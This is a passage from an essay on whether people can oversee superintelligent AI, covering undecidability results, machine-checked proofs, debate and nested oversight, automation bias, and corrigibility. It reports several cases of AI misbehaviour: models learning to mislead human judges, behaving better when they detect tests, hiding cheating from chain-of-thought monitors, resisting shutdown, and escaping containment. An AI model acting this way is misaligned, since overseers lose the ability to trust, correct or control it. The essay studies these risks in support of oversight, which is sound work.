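The journal version, *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021), adds the concession that computer scientists often accept approximate solutions to unsolvable problems. At best, overseers would therefore face an "arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate", which would leave them far from helpless. One of the researchers' institutions nevertheless publicised the paper under the title *We wouldn't be able to control superintelligent machines*.

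### What the theorem leaves open

*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), objects that the theorem concerns all possible programs, while engineers care about particular ones. Pythagoras' theorem can be proved even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, and engineers have proved that certain operating systems are correctly implemented. CSER adds that developers could design an AI that doesn't run arbitrary programs. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) likewise recommends building systems from operations already proved to be aligned, rather than trying to check an arbitrary model afterwards.

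Alfonseca and colleagues point out that the theorem also applies to ordinary software. Nobody can prove that opening an app will not set off a chain of events that launches nuclear missiles, and people use their phones anyway. They doubt that this practical confidence would carry over to a superintelligence that kept adapting, which is reasonable but doesn't follow from the halting problem.

The proof rules out a detector that is never wrong in either direction, but not a gatekeeper who refuses every program he cannot certify. He would turn away some harmless programs, but if his certificates were sound, he would never let a harmful one through. Pérez-Acle works out what a gatekeeper of this general kind can guarantee. This approach sacrifices some usefulness, perhaps a great deal. Alfonseca and colleagues think that a machine able to help with epidemics, poverty and climate change could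 not be restricted enough for formal verification.

CSER may be right about what developers *could* build, but developers have not followed its advice so far, and the agents that companies now sell can write and run code. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) notes that today's AI agents combine a language model with a general computing device. The model alone performs a limited computation at each step, but with the device it can run any program. The paper describes an agent that starts an ordinary program and requests a dangerous one if the first ever finishes, which recreates the halting problem in a realistic setting. It also shows that agents that are each provably safe can become unsafe when combined.

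### Later theorems and what they assume

Pérez-Acle asks which rules a gatekeeper can enforce using only evidence that a machine can check in finite time.

| Rule | Can evidence always confirm a violation? | Can evidence always confirm compliance? |
|---|---|---|
| Never perform a forbidden action | Yes, by watching | No |
| Never let published output depend on a secret | No | No |
| Eventually answer every request | No | No |
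| Any of these, judged only over the first T steps | Yes | Yes, at a cost of about T steps |

He tested the idea on 2.2 million random programs and found that the troublesome cases are "adversarial rather than typical", meaning they rarely turn up unless someone constructs them. This is reassuring for people checking ordinary software, but less so if the program's author is a superintelligence with a reason to get past the check.

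As the last row shows, a time limit makes every question answerable, but for some programs a checker can do little except run them for nearly the whole period. An overseer could do this in a sealed copy of the environment, if the copy was good enough. Franco and Gershenson find that the problem stays intractable in general even for agents with bounded memory and running time. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves a more hopeful result for short periods, that efficient checks are possible within a fixed horizon. But such a check would miss a harm that develops after the horizon, and Jonas worried most about slow, cumulative harms.

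Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, considers systems that rewrite themselves. He accepts that people could in principle certify one fixed, finite system, though perhaps only with enormous resources. He proves that no general procedure can determine whether a safety property will survive the next rewrite, but acknowledges that it may survive anyway. He infers that only "narrow" AI can have a lasting certificate, but this inference relies on treating a system that has stopped changing as no longer general. A frozen model that could do every job a person can do would count as narrow on that definition. Developers who wanted a lasting guarantee might forbid the system from rewriting itself.

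In *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) adapt Turing's halting-problem argument to show that, under their strict definitions, an accurate and trusted system cannot have human-level reasoning. A system is accurate if it never makes a false claim, though it may decline to answer, and trusted if people assume that it is accurate. Human-level reasoning requires solving everything that people can provably solve. The proof uses a program that asks the system whether the program itself will finish, loops forever if the answer is yes, and finishes otherwise. An accurate system can never answer yes, because the answer would be false, so the program finishes. People who trust the system can prove this, but the system itself cannot give the answer. Panigrahy and Sharan accept that looser versions of all three properties might be compatible and useful.

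*The Alignment Trap* (2025) makes wider claims, including a theorem that safe policies have "measure zero" among all policies. Roughly, this means that a policy chosen at random would almost certainly be unsafe. But engineers do not choose designs at random, so the theorem does not rule out their building a safe system. Builders can make houses even though nearly every way of piling up bricks fails to make one.

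### Yampolskiy and perpetual safety

Roman Yampolskiy has surveyed many such limits. In *On Controllability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2020) complains that researchers study how to control advanced AI without first showing that it can be controlled. He argues that they can at best achieve "Safer AI", never 100 per cent safe AI, and that this isn't enough when humanity's existence is at stake.

Yampolskiy analyses the hardest case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, because a solution to it would also handle the easier ones. But people who could not control such a system might still control a less able one, or one that could not modify itself. Yampolskiy agrees about the easiest cases, since anyone can verify a program that plays noughts and crosses. He expects technology to force people to face the hardest case eventually, but that is a prediction about human choices and can't be derived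 from computability theory.

*Why They Disagree* (2025) reconstructs an argument from one of Roman Yampolskiy's interviews as a series of premises. He argues that permanent control of a superintelligence would require a "perpetual safety machine", comparable to a perpetual motion machine. Developers would have to write the most complex software ever made without any bugs, then keep it bug-free for a century or more. Nobody has ever maintained complex software that way, and there would be no second chance.

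The comparison with perpetual motion makes Yampolskiy's argument look stronger than it is, because perpetual motion violates a law of physics and nobody has found a law that permanent safety would violate. Also, not every bug would be fatal. But he is right that risk accumulates over time. If the chance of disaster is 1 per cent every year, the chance of getting through a century is 0.99^100, or about 37 per cent. If the annual risk starts at 1 per cent and then halves each year, the total stays below 2 per cent forever. His case therefore depends on whether people would get better at control faster than the systems became harder to control, which surveys of worst-case theorems cannot settle.

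### The record of forecasting AI

People have been forecasting the progress of AI for about seventy years, and they have often been too optimistic. In 1958, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two of the field's founders, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took nearly forty. The thirty years Vinge predicted also passed without a superhuman machine.

More recent forecasters have often erred in the other direction. When the containment theorem appeared in a journal, Alfonseca said that experts thought AGI might be a century or more away (Yuan, 2021). Five years later, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) gave a median date for AGI of 2050 from its expert panel and 2047 from forecasters with strong records. Both medians are conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, and they use a demanding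 definition, under which AGI must outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

Forecasts about particular tests are easier to score. In a tournament that the same institute ran in 2022, the strong forecasters gave a 2.3 per cent chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts gave 8.6 per cent. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025. In another report, from 2026, the institute judged from recent benchmark results that its median expert was still substantially underestimating progress.

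Some benchmarks became obsolete within months. The best score on FrontierMath Tier 4 was about 5 per cent when the test came out in July 2025. The Chinese outlet QbitAI reported that by September 2026 GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 per cent on a corrected version with 43 problems instead of 50, and that the test's owner, Epoch AI, had declared it saturated. ARC-AGI-3 asks systems to work out the rules of unfamiliar environments, all of which people can solve. The ARC Prize Foundation reported that the best score rose from 0.5 per cent in March 2026 to 30 per cent in July and 62.7 per cent in September. The September model reached 99.9 per cent with software features designed by OpenAI.

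Meanwhile, some forecasts of AGI have moved later. The median forecast on Metaculus for the first general AI system moved from about 2031 in early 2025 to October 2032 by July 2026, though nobody will know whether the earlier date was wrong until it has passed. AI can improve rapidly on tests even as the expected date for AGI moves later, because a system can master a test without mastering everything the test was supposed to represent.

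A developer can use such poor forecasts prudently by planning for the whole range of dates. Forecasters think the event is as likely to happen before the median date as after it, so a laboratory that aims to have its safeguards ready by that date accepts a roughly even chance of being late.

### Forecasting what a system can do and what it will do

All these forecasts concern capability, but the argument that prudent oversight is impossible is mainly about behaviour, which is harder to forecast. Someone could have correctly predicted that the models of 2026 would be good at breaking into computers without foreseeing that OpenAI's agents would attack the AI platform Hugging Face during a test that July.

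Tests are also better at revealing abilities than at ruling out misconduct. Proving a hard theorem once shows that a model can do it, but behaving well a thousand times doesn't show that it always will. Similarly, Pérez-Acle's gatekeeper can confirm a violation by watching but cannot confirm every case of compliance. The thousand good results are still evidence, and Aquinas thought that experience of what happens for the most part was enough for human prudence. But past behaviour is a useful guide only if new situations resemble the old ones, and a system that becomes much more capable will have opportunities that it never had during testing.

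Even people who predicted a system's behaviour perfectly might not foresee its consequences. Großmann imagines an AI that helps a drug company improve how a protein binds. The work looks harmless until a new pathogen emerges that relies on similar binding, which makes the knowledge dangerous. A human chemist could have made the same contribution with no more foresight. Großmann compares such cases to negligence law, which judges people by what they could have known when they acted. By that standard, a surprise does not prove that a developer was imprudent. But ignorance would not excuse a developer who had good reason to expect surprises and built a system that nobody could correct after one.

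## Can people judge work they could not have done themselves?

Overseers who can't foresee what a system will do may still be able to judge what it has done. Aristotle says in the *Politics* that the occupant of a house judges it better than the builder, and that a dinner guest judges the feast better than the cook. So a system's superiority isn't enough to show that people couldn't judge its work competently. But a guest can judge only what he tastes, and might enjoy a dish that contains a slow poison. Overseers might likewise approve work whose harms they can't yet detect.

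### When checking is easier than producing

Most people need a while to find two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051, but they can check in a minute that 83 × 97 is an answer. Computer scientists call the large class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly NP. For many of these problems, such as drawing up a school timetable without clashes, nobody knows a quick way to find a solution.

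Such checks work because success is exactly defined and the evidence is short enough to read through. Claims that something is absent often lack such evidence. One faulty line proves that a program has a flaw, but there is usually no comparably short proof that a million-line program has none. Writing a program with a hidden flaw can therefore be easier than finding the flaw, particularly if the author hid it deliberately.

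When people lack time or a clear criterion, they tend to go by whether the work looks right. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured this effect in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) trains a model to produce answers that people approve of. The researchers gave people three to ten minutes to judge a model's answers to reading questions and programming problems. Although nobody had told the model to deceive anyone, the training made it better at convincing people but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers they accepted rose by 24 percentage points on the reading questions and 18 on the programming problems.

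### Mathematics that nobody has read

Mathematicians had to judge work beyond their own abilities before AI produced any. In 1998 Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson presented a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which holds that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than the way grocers stack oranges. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática* recounts that twelve referees spent four years on the proof and said they were 99 per cent sure of it. Hales then started a project to check the proof by computer, and finished it in 2014.

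Many mathematicians now use a programming language called Lean. A person or an AI writes out a proof as code, and a small program called the kernel checks every step against the axioms of logic. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* contrasts the kernel, which follows fixed rules literally, with modern AI models, which are statistical. The kernel needs no mathematical insight to check a proof, and as long as it has no bugs, even an ingenious author cannot get an invalid proof past it.

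The hardest trial of this method so far came on 20 November 2026. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had developed with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the distribution of the prime numbers. His proof consisted of 17 million lines of Lean code, far more than anyone could read. A day later, the people who maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified it. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) sets out four checks:

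1. The statement is the right one. Mathlib already contained a statement of the hypothesis, which experts had vetted.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people compiled it and obtained the same exported file.
3. The code proves that statement and not merely a similar one. Two independent tools compared them.
4. The proof is valid. Several checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the export. Two of them also have a mathematical guarantee, which rests on set theory, against ever passing an invalid argument.

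Using several checkers reduced the risk of accepting a false proof, because separately written checkers are unlikely to share a bug. Two months earlier, the security firm Trail of Bits had found a bug that let Lean mark a bogus proof of Fermat's Last Theorem as checked, as described in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026). The bug affected every stable version up to 4.33.1, and the next version fixed it. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology also verified the Riemann proof on his own computer, according to Eisenstadt and Metz in *Anthropic researcher claims AI helped solve 150-year-old Riemann hypothesis*. Xataka reports that he put the chance of something being amiss at approximately zero.

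The certificate covers the classical hypothesis. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains that Alpöge also claims to have proved a more general version. In December the Clay Mathematics Institute had not decided whether to award him its million-dollar prize for a solution. The institute's rules require publication in a peer-reviewed journal and two years of scrutiny.

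Nobody yet fully understands the proof, including Alpöge. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* quotes him admitting that his summary of the parts Claude worked out "might make zero sense". The same article observes that people once had to follow a theorem's reasoning to check it, so convincing them also meant explaining it. Slides from Lean (2026) describe an earlier, smaller case in which the two were separated. The Fields medallist Peter Scholze had lingering doubts about one of his own theorems, and a team led by Johan Commelin verified it in Lean without fully understanding the proof.

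The Riemann case shows that people can sometimes judge work they could not have done. No one alive could understand the proof, but people established that it was correct. They could do this because they had built the proof checker and agreed on the statement to be proved before the proof arrived. This preparation, which took years, is a good example of prudence in guiding a development.

### What the certificate covers

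A proof checker tests one narrow question, and people can easily think it has settled a wider one. OpenAI's claim about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, is an example. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced that an internal system had proved that a smooth flow can break down in finite time, and the company published both a written proof and a Lean version. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that, by OpenAI's account, the model took 88 hours to find the solution, and formalisation and verification took another 17.

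Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, found that the Lean code doesn't match the written argument, though readers could reasonably have assumed that the code confirmed it. One estimate in the written argument controls a quantity with four extra derivatives of a function, while the nearest result in the code needs five and is proved differently. A second estimate differs more substantially.

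They illustrate the general problem with a school algebra exercise, which is to show that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra an argument based on a wrong factorisation, (x − 1)(x + 1)², and asked it to translate that argument into Lean. The model returned a valid proof that used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Anyone who took this proof as a check on the original argument would have accepted a false step. They also prove that translating mathematical prose faithfully is, in general, harder than the halting problem. Like the theorem about containing a superintelligence, this result leaves open whether a careful mathematician can translate a particular paper faithfully.

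Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that OpenAI's written proof is wrong, and they accept that the code proves the theorem. Hansen told Hindustan Times the same in *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI said its models may have found two distinct proofs. After the Riemann announcement, news reports still described the Navier–Stokes proof as apparently correct but not fully vetted. UA.News' *Інститут Клея не вирішив, чи дати $1 млн за розв’язання гіпотези Рімана*, citing the BBC, added that people had not checked the Navier–Stokes proof with the same confidence as the Riemann proof.

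Another OpenAI result, on the equations physicists use for three of the four fundamental forces, relied on the same division of labour. In November, a committee of five physicists confirmed that a Lean proof of about a million lines addressed the first half of the Yang–Mills problem. Their job was to check that the code stated the right problem, which people with the right training could do. They wrote that "we do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page written version, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*.

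Work that had not been checked by machine ran into more problems. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of results. Within a day it withdrew three of the manuscripts over a sign error, as Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reported. The error was in one manuscript, and the other two depended on it. OpenAI also repaired proofs and corrected claims in fourteen others, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

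By late November, about 42 per cent of the main results had a Lean version. Sutherland, quoted in Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), expects most of the work to be correct or fixable, but he also expects some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He worries mainly about the results without a Lean proof. In February, OpenAI had acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that such research-level arguments are hard to verify without expert review.

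Expert review is slow, though. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London went through thirty manuscripts in his own field, found seven relevant, and noted that one had a Lean proof. Another mathematician was overwhelmed by the list of abstracts alone, which ran to about forty pages. OpenAI says a result took, on average, the equivalent of about three hours of reasoning by one of its commercial models, while a referee might spend weeks on the same result. Even when a human can check a result much more easily than produce it, checking can still take longer than a machine needs to produce the next one.

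### Advice that no machine can check

Suppose a government asks a very capable AI how to keep two neighbouring countries from going to war over the next twenty years. Officials can check the plan's citations and arithmetic and look for contradictions. But they can't check it against an exact statement of the goal, as they could check a proof against Mathlib's agreed statement of the Riemann hypothesis, because no one can write down exactly what a good policy is. Even if there is no war, officials can't tell whether the plan prevented one, because they never see what would have happened had they chosen differently.

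The answer also comes too late to be much use. After twenty years, the government may have acted on thousands of other recommendations from the same system. Weather forecasters, in contrast, find out the next day whether they were right, and anyone can compile their record without knowing any meteorology. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Philip Tetlock compiled a similar record of forecasts by 284 political experts over nearly two decades, and found that many did little better than simple rules of thumb. So even with human advisers, people had been relying on untested reputations.

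An AI strategic adviser could build a record on short-term questions, and it would be prudent to demand one. The record would be stronger evidence of the system's ability than of its aims, since a system that wanted influence would also have a reason to answer those questions well.

Whether a powerful AI is safe to release is more like the question about war than the Riemann hypothesis. Engineers can state and prove some properties of software, but no one has an exact definition of harm that covers everything a superintelligence might do. The premise that people cannot judge work they could not have done themselves is therefore weakest in mathematics and strongest in questions like this one, where prudence is most needed.

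### Debate and critique

Researchers have tried to use other AI systems to help people check more than they could alone. Methods meant to let weaker overseers supervise stronger systems are called scalable oversight. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed one of the best known in *AI safety via debate*. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers and point out flaws in each other's case, and a person decides who won. The person only has to recognise a flaw once a debater has pointed it out. The proposal depends on the hope that refuting a lie is easier than telling one convincingly.

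Experiments with human judges give that hope some support. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), people answered questions about stories that only the AI debaters could read. The judges chose correctly 88 per cent of the time, against 60 per cent without a debate. But they could have understood the stories if they had been allowed to read them, and they could follow any passage a debater quoted. A judge who lacks the ability to understand the subject is in a worse position, and the experiment is weaker evidence about how well she would do.

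In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) turned to questions on which people already hold opinions. Participants judged factual claims about COVID-19 after hearing either two opposing AI advisers or a single one. Debate improved their accuracy by up to 10 per cent overall. It helped people who began with mainstream beliefs most, but it also moved some sceptics towards the right answer. Outside the experiment, there would have been no agreed answers to score either group against.

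A second method is to have one AI critique another's work. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese and colleagues, 2024) reports that a critic OpenAI trained to review computer code caught more bugs than the human reviewers the company had hired, but also reported bugs that didn't exist. People working with the critic caught about as many real bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer false ones. This is a good reason to keep a person in the process, at least while that person can still tell which reported bugs are real.

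In debate experiments with human participants, Barnes and Christiano (2020) found that someone can construct a long argument containing an error that neither side can locate. The honest debater then knows that the conclusion is false but can't show the judge the error. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras designed a version of debate in which the honest side can win without far more computing power than its opponent. Their proof assumes that the argument doesn't depend on tiny differences in probability, and many real disputes might not meet that condition.

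### How oversight fares as the gap widens

In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), Engels, Baek and colleagues tried to measure how quickly oversight fails as the capability gap grows. They treated oversight as a game between an overseer and a stronger system trying to get past it. Both players were language models, each with an Elo rating for general ability and a separate rating for the particular game.

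A model's game rating rises in a straight line with its general ability, except for a flat stretch at each end. Below some level of general ability, the model plays so badly that small improvements don't help. Above a certain level, it already plays about as well as anyone can, so more intelligence makes no difference. Noughts and crosses has a low ceiling, so a bright child can draw against any superintelligence. Oversight of a vastly superior system is more promising for tasks with a low ceiling, if the overseer can reach that ceiling.

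The model was first tested on a version of the mathematical game Nim, then fitted to four games meant to resemble oversight. In Debate, two sides argue before a judge. In Mafia, a party game, players try to identify a hidden opponent. In Backdoor Code, the overseer must find a deliberate flaw in a program. Wargames is a contest of strategy.

They then considered nested oversight, in which a trusted model supervises a somewhat stronger one. If the supervision succeeds, the stronger model becomes trusted and supervises the next, and so on up to the system that people want to oversee. This keeps the gap in ability between each overseer and the model it supervises small, but every step has to succeed.

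Some invented numbers illustrate the trade-off between the size and number of steps. Suppose that an overseer has a 400-point advantage over an equally able system, because checking is easier than deceiving, and that the total gap in ability is 800 points. By the Elo formula, a single overseer would succeed about 9 per cent of the time. If the gap were split into four steps of 200 points, each step would succeed 76 per cent of the time, and all four would succeed 33 per cent of the time. With eight steps, the overall figure would fall to 27 per cent. Without the initial advantage, extra steps would only lower the chance of success, so nesting can't make up for its absence.

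For a gap of 400 general Elo points between the first overseer and the final system, Engels and colleagues calculated these rates of success for nested oversight:

| Game | Oversight succeeds |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

Success rates fall further with stronger systems. In the last two games, the overseers did barely better than the 9 per cent that the Elo formula gives any underdog at that gap. They did much better in Debate, which fits the hope behind it, but a safeguard that fails about half the time is no basis for trusting a system that could do irreparable harm.

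These results come from particular games and a fitted curve. The overseers were language models without the time, colleagues and outside records that a human institution could use. The stronger player was hostile in every round, whereas a real system might not be. Losing one round is also less serious than losing control of a system, if the overseers get another round. On the other hand, the games have fixed rules that both sides know, and a superintelligence may not stay within the situations its overseers planned for. Nobody knows how many Elo points would separate it from people, or whether the straight part of the fitted curve would continue that far. The figures are more useful as evidence that success varies greatly from task to task than as an estimate of humanity's chances.

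### Overseers who trust too much

Human overseers also tend to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. Psychologists call this automation bias and have studied it since well before modern AI, for example in pilots. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested for it in *Automation Bias in Mammography* by showing 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested category that supposedly came from an AI. Inexperienced radiologists chose the correct category about 80 per cent of the time when the suggestion was right, but only about 20 per cent of the time when it was wrong. The very experienced ones fell from 82 per cent to 46 per cent.

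These people could have done the work themselves, and they had every reason to look closely at the images. Their experience protected them somewhat, but an overseer of superhuman work has no comparable experience. She would also usually be right to defer. If a system is correct 999 times in 1,000, overruling it on instinct makes the results worse, but the one error may be what she is there to catch.

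People are bad at finding rare things, even when no machine is advising them. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to search cluttered pictures for a target, much as airport staff search luggage. The volunteers missed the target 7 per cent of the time when half of the pictures contained it, and 30 per cent of the time when only 1 per cent did. An AI that rarely misbehaved would make its overseers' task more like the search for the rarer target.

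False alarms tire people as well. A monitor might catch nearly every harmful action but wrongly flag 1 per cent of the harmless ones. If the system it watches takes 10,000 actions a day and one of them is harmful, the overseer gets about a hundred false alarms for each real one. After a few weeks, most people would start to dismiss alarms without checking them. Employers can rotate staff, keep them alert by planting known errors, and limit how many cases each person reviews. These measures cost money and slow the system down, so a firm racing its competitors has a reason to skip them.

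The skill itself can also fade. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies at four Polish centres before and after doctors there began using AI to spot growths called adenomas. In examinations without AI, doctors found at least one adenoma 28.4 per cent of the time before the change and 22.4 per cent after it. The study was observational, so something else may have caused the drop. If AI was responsible, the drop is a medical example of the deskilling that Vallor fears in moral judgement. Mathematics may soon provide another test, because young mathematicians learn to recognise a bad argument largely by making arguments of their own.

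### When the evidence itself becomes less reliable

Overseers could work around many of these weaknesses if they could trust what they saw during testing. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, makes test results harder to trust. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) gave models a thousand transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. Given one of each, the best model would correctly pick out the test about 83 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for people and 50 per cent for random guessing.

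Recognising a test matters only if it changes how the model behaves, and Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) found that it sometimes does. They trained OpenAI's o3 model not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule, and the rate in their tests dropped from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent. But the models took fewer covert actions when they believed they were being tested than when they believed the situation was real. The researchers could not rule out that part of the improvement came from the models getting better at noticing tests.

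Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives overseers more evidence. Researchers call this text the chain of thought, and call it monitorable to the extent that a reader can use it to detect misbehaviour. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) reports that a weaker model could catch a stronger one cheating on programming tasks by reading its reasoning, and that this worked much better than watching its actions alone. This is one of the more encouraging results for weak overseers, but when the researchers trained the stronger model to avoid suspicious thoughts, it kept cheating and eventually stopped writing down its intention.

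A model's written reasoning can also be incomplete without any such training. Anthropic researchers put hints in test questions and looked at cases where the hint had changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of those cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39 per cent (Chen, Benton and colleagues, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, 2025). OpenAI's September 2026 statement on the monitorability of GPT-6 Astra is further evidence that overseers can rely on readable reasoning less than before.

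An overseer would be foolish to stop reading a model's reasoning, because it may still reveal a plan that nobody could have detected from the output. But finding no such plan in the reasoning is only weak evidence that none exists, and the evidence is weaker if developers have trained the model on how its reasoning looks. Checking Alpöge's 17 million lines with Lean's kernel avoids this problem, because a proof's validity doesn't depend on what its author was thinking.

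## Can the system's design make up for its makers' limits?

Lean's kernel can check a proof by an author of any ability, because people settled what counts as a proof before the author started work. Some researchers hope to do something similar for an AI's conduct by choosing a design that keeps the system safe even when its overseers can't follow what it does. People would then do much of the judging early, while they still guided the development and no AI had surpassed them.

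The system's makers could limit what it can do so that its overseers don't need to match its intelligence. They could also use its superior judgement to decide what it should do.

### A machine that accepts correction

Instrumental convergence could lead a system to resist correction even if nobody gave it a wish to survive. Bostrom (2012) points out in *The Superintelligent Will* that an agent is more likely to achieve a future goal if it still has that goal later, which gives it a reason to protect the goal from change. For software, he considers keeping the goal more basic than self-preservation, since another copy could carry on the work. He allows that an agent might still change its goal so that others would trust it to keep a bargain, or because it has a final goal about what its own goals should be.

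Corrigibility would be an exception that designers create on purpose. In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues set four requirements for a corrigible system. It should tolerate or assist its makers' attempts to correct it, avoid deceiving or manipulating them, keep its safety mechanisms working or at least report when they break, and pass these properties on to any system it builds.

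This is difficult even for a machine with a simple off button. Suppose a robot scores 10 points for finishing a job and 0 if someone presses the button, which it expects to happen half the time. It can disable the button, but it loses 1 point for doing so. Leaving the button alone has an expected score of 5 and disabling it has a score of 9, so the robot disables it.

Soares and colleagues examine utility indifference, a remedy that compensates the robot for whatever it loses when someone presses the button. With 10 points of compensation, leaving the button alone is worth 10 whether or not anyone presses it, and disabling it is still worth 9, so the robot leaves it alone. But if the button's wire frays and fixing it would lose the robot 1 point, the robot won't fix it, because a working button is worth nothing to the robot. If the designers set the compensation too high, the robot has a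 reason to get someone to press the button. Soares and colleagues conclude that no known proposal met all their conditions.

Another approach makes the AI uncertain about its goal. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a version in which a person and an AI share a goal that only the person knows. The AI has to learn the goal from the person, which gives it a reason to accept correction.

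In *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues found that the strength of that reason depends on who judges better. In a simplified case, an AI's plan would either gain the person 10 points or lose them 10, and the AI believes the probability of a gain is p, which is at least one half. The AI can go ahead or let the person decide, and it expects the person to judge such plans wrongly a fraction e of the time. Going ahead is worth 10(2p − 1) points on average and deferring is worth 10(p − e), so the AI should defer only if e is less than 1 − p, which means the person is less likely to be wrong than the AI is.

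This works well for a household robot that knows less than its owner. But a superintelligence that judged plans better than people do, and knew it, would have no such reason to accept their veto. To be corrigible, it would have to accept correction from people it believed were mistaken.

Developers have not shown that they can reliably produce that disposition even in today's systems. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which models resisted shutdown when their objectives were incomplete. Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* describes incidents in 2026 in which agents escaped containment to cheat on their tasks and tried to avoid detection.

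Even with a perfectly corrigible system, people would have to decide who may shut it down and when. Corrigibility would let them repair mistakes, but they would have to notice them first.

### Proving that a system is safe

Dalrymple and colleagues use the name "guaranteed safe AI" for designs that try to rule out the worst mistakes in advance. These designs have three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions would affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that, if the world model is right, the AI meets the specification, or at least puts a reliable upper limit on the chance that it doesn't.

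They want a change like one that happened in civil engineering. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but a better theory of structures later brought the failure rate below 0.4 per cent per decade.

For a self-driving car, the world model would cover the vehicle, the roads, the weather and the ways other drivers might behave. The specification would contain traffic rules and a ban on collisions. While the car drove, a monitor would check whether the model's assumptions still held, and a simpler backup system would take over if they didn't. No one would need to understand how the AI chooses its route. No one would need to read the proof either, because a checker only a few hundred lines long can verify it.

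The guarantee is only as reliable as the world model, though. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple case in which the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. A plan proved safe over n steps is then safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. If ε is one in 10,000, this minimum is about 90 per cent over 1,000 steps and about 37 per cent over 10,000.

Critics object that the world is too complicated to model well enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that an AI dangerous enough to carry out elaborate plans reliably would have to predict the world well, so good enough models must be possible. But this shows only that a superintelligence could have such a model, and people need one they can inspect. They accept that a highly accurate model of human behaviour would amount to an AGI. They suggest listing a range of things people might do and requiring the AI to be safe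 whichever of them people do. This would keep the model readable, but it might leave few useful plans that anyone could certify as safe.

A model that predicts well can still lead to unsafe decisions. In the survey *Towards Safe World Models*, Yu (2026) warns that errors can also enter through what a system observes, what it remembers and how it carries out a plan.

The specification may be harder still. No one has an exact definition of harm, so engineers often use a measurable substitute. According to Goodhart's law, such a substitute tends to stop being a good measure once it becomes a target. A hospital AI that had to minimise deaths within thirty days of surgery could do so by keeping dying patients alive until day 31. A more capable AI would find more of these loopholes, so its specification would have to be more accurate. Dalrymple and colleagues see easier opportunities in narrow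 tasks, such as building a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens.

By 2026, unexpectedly fast progress in AI had changed the largest project based on the idea, the Safeguarded AI programme of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder. Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that he stopped selecting a team to develop specialised AI for it because he expected ordinary frontier models to soon have many of the same abilities.

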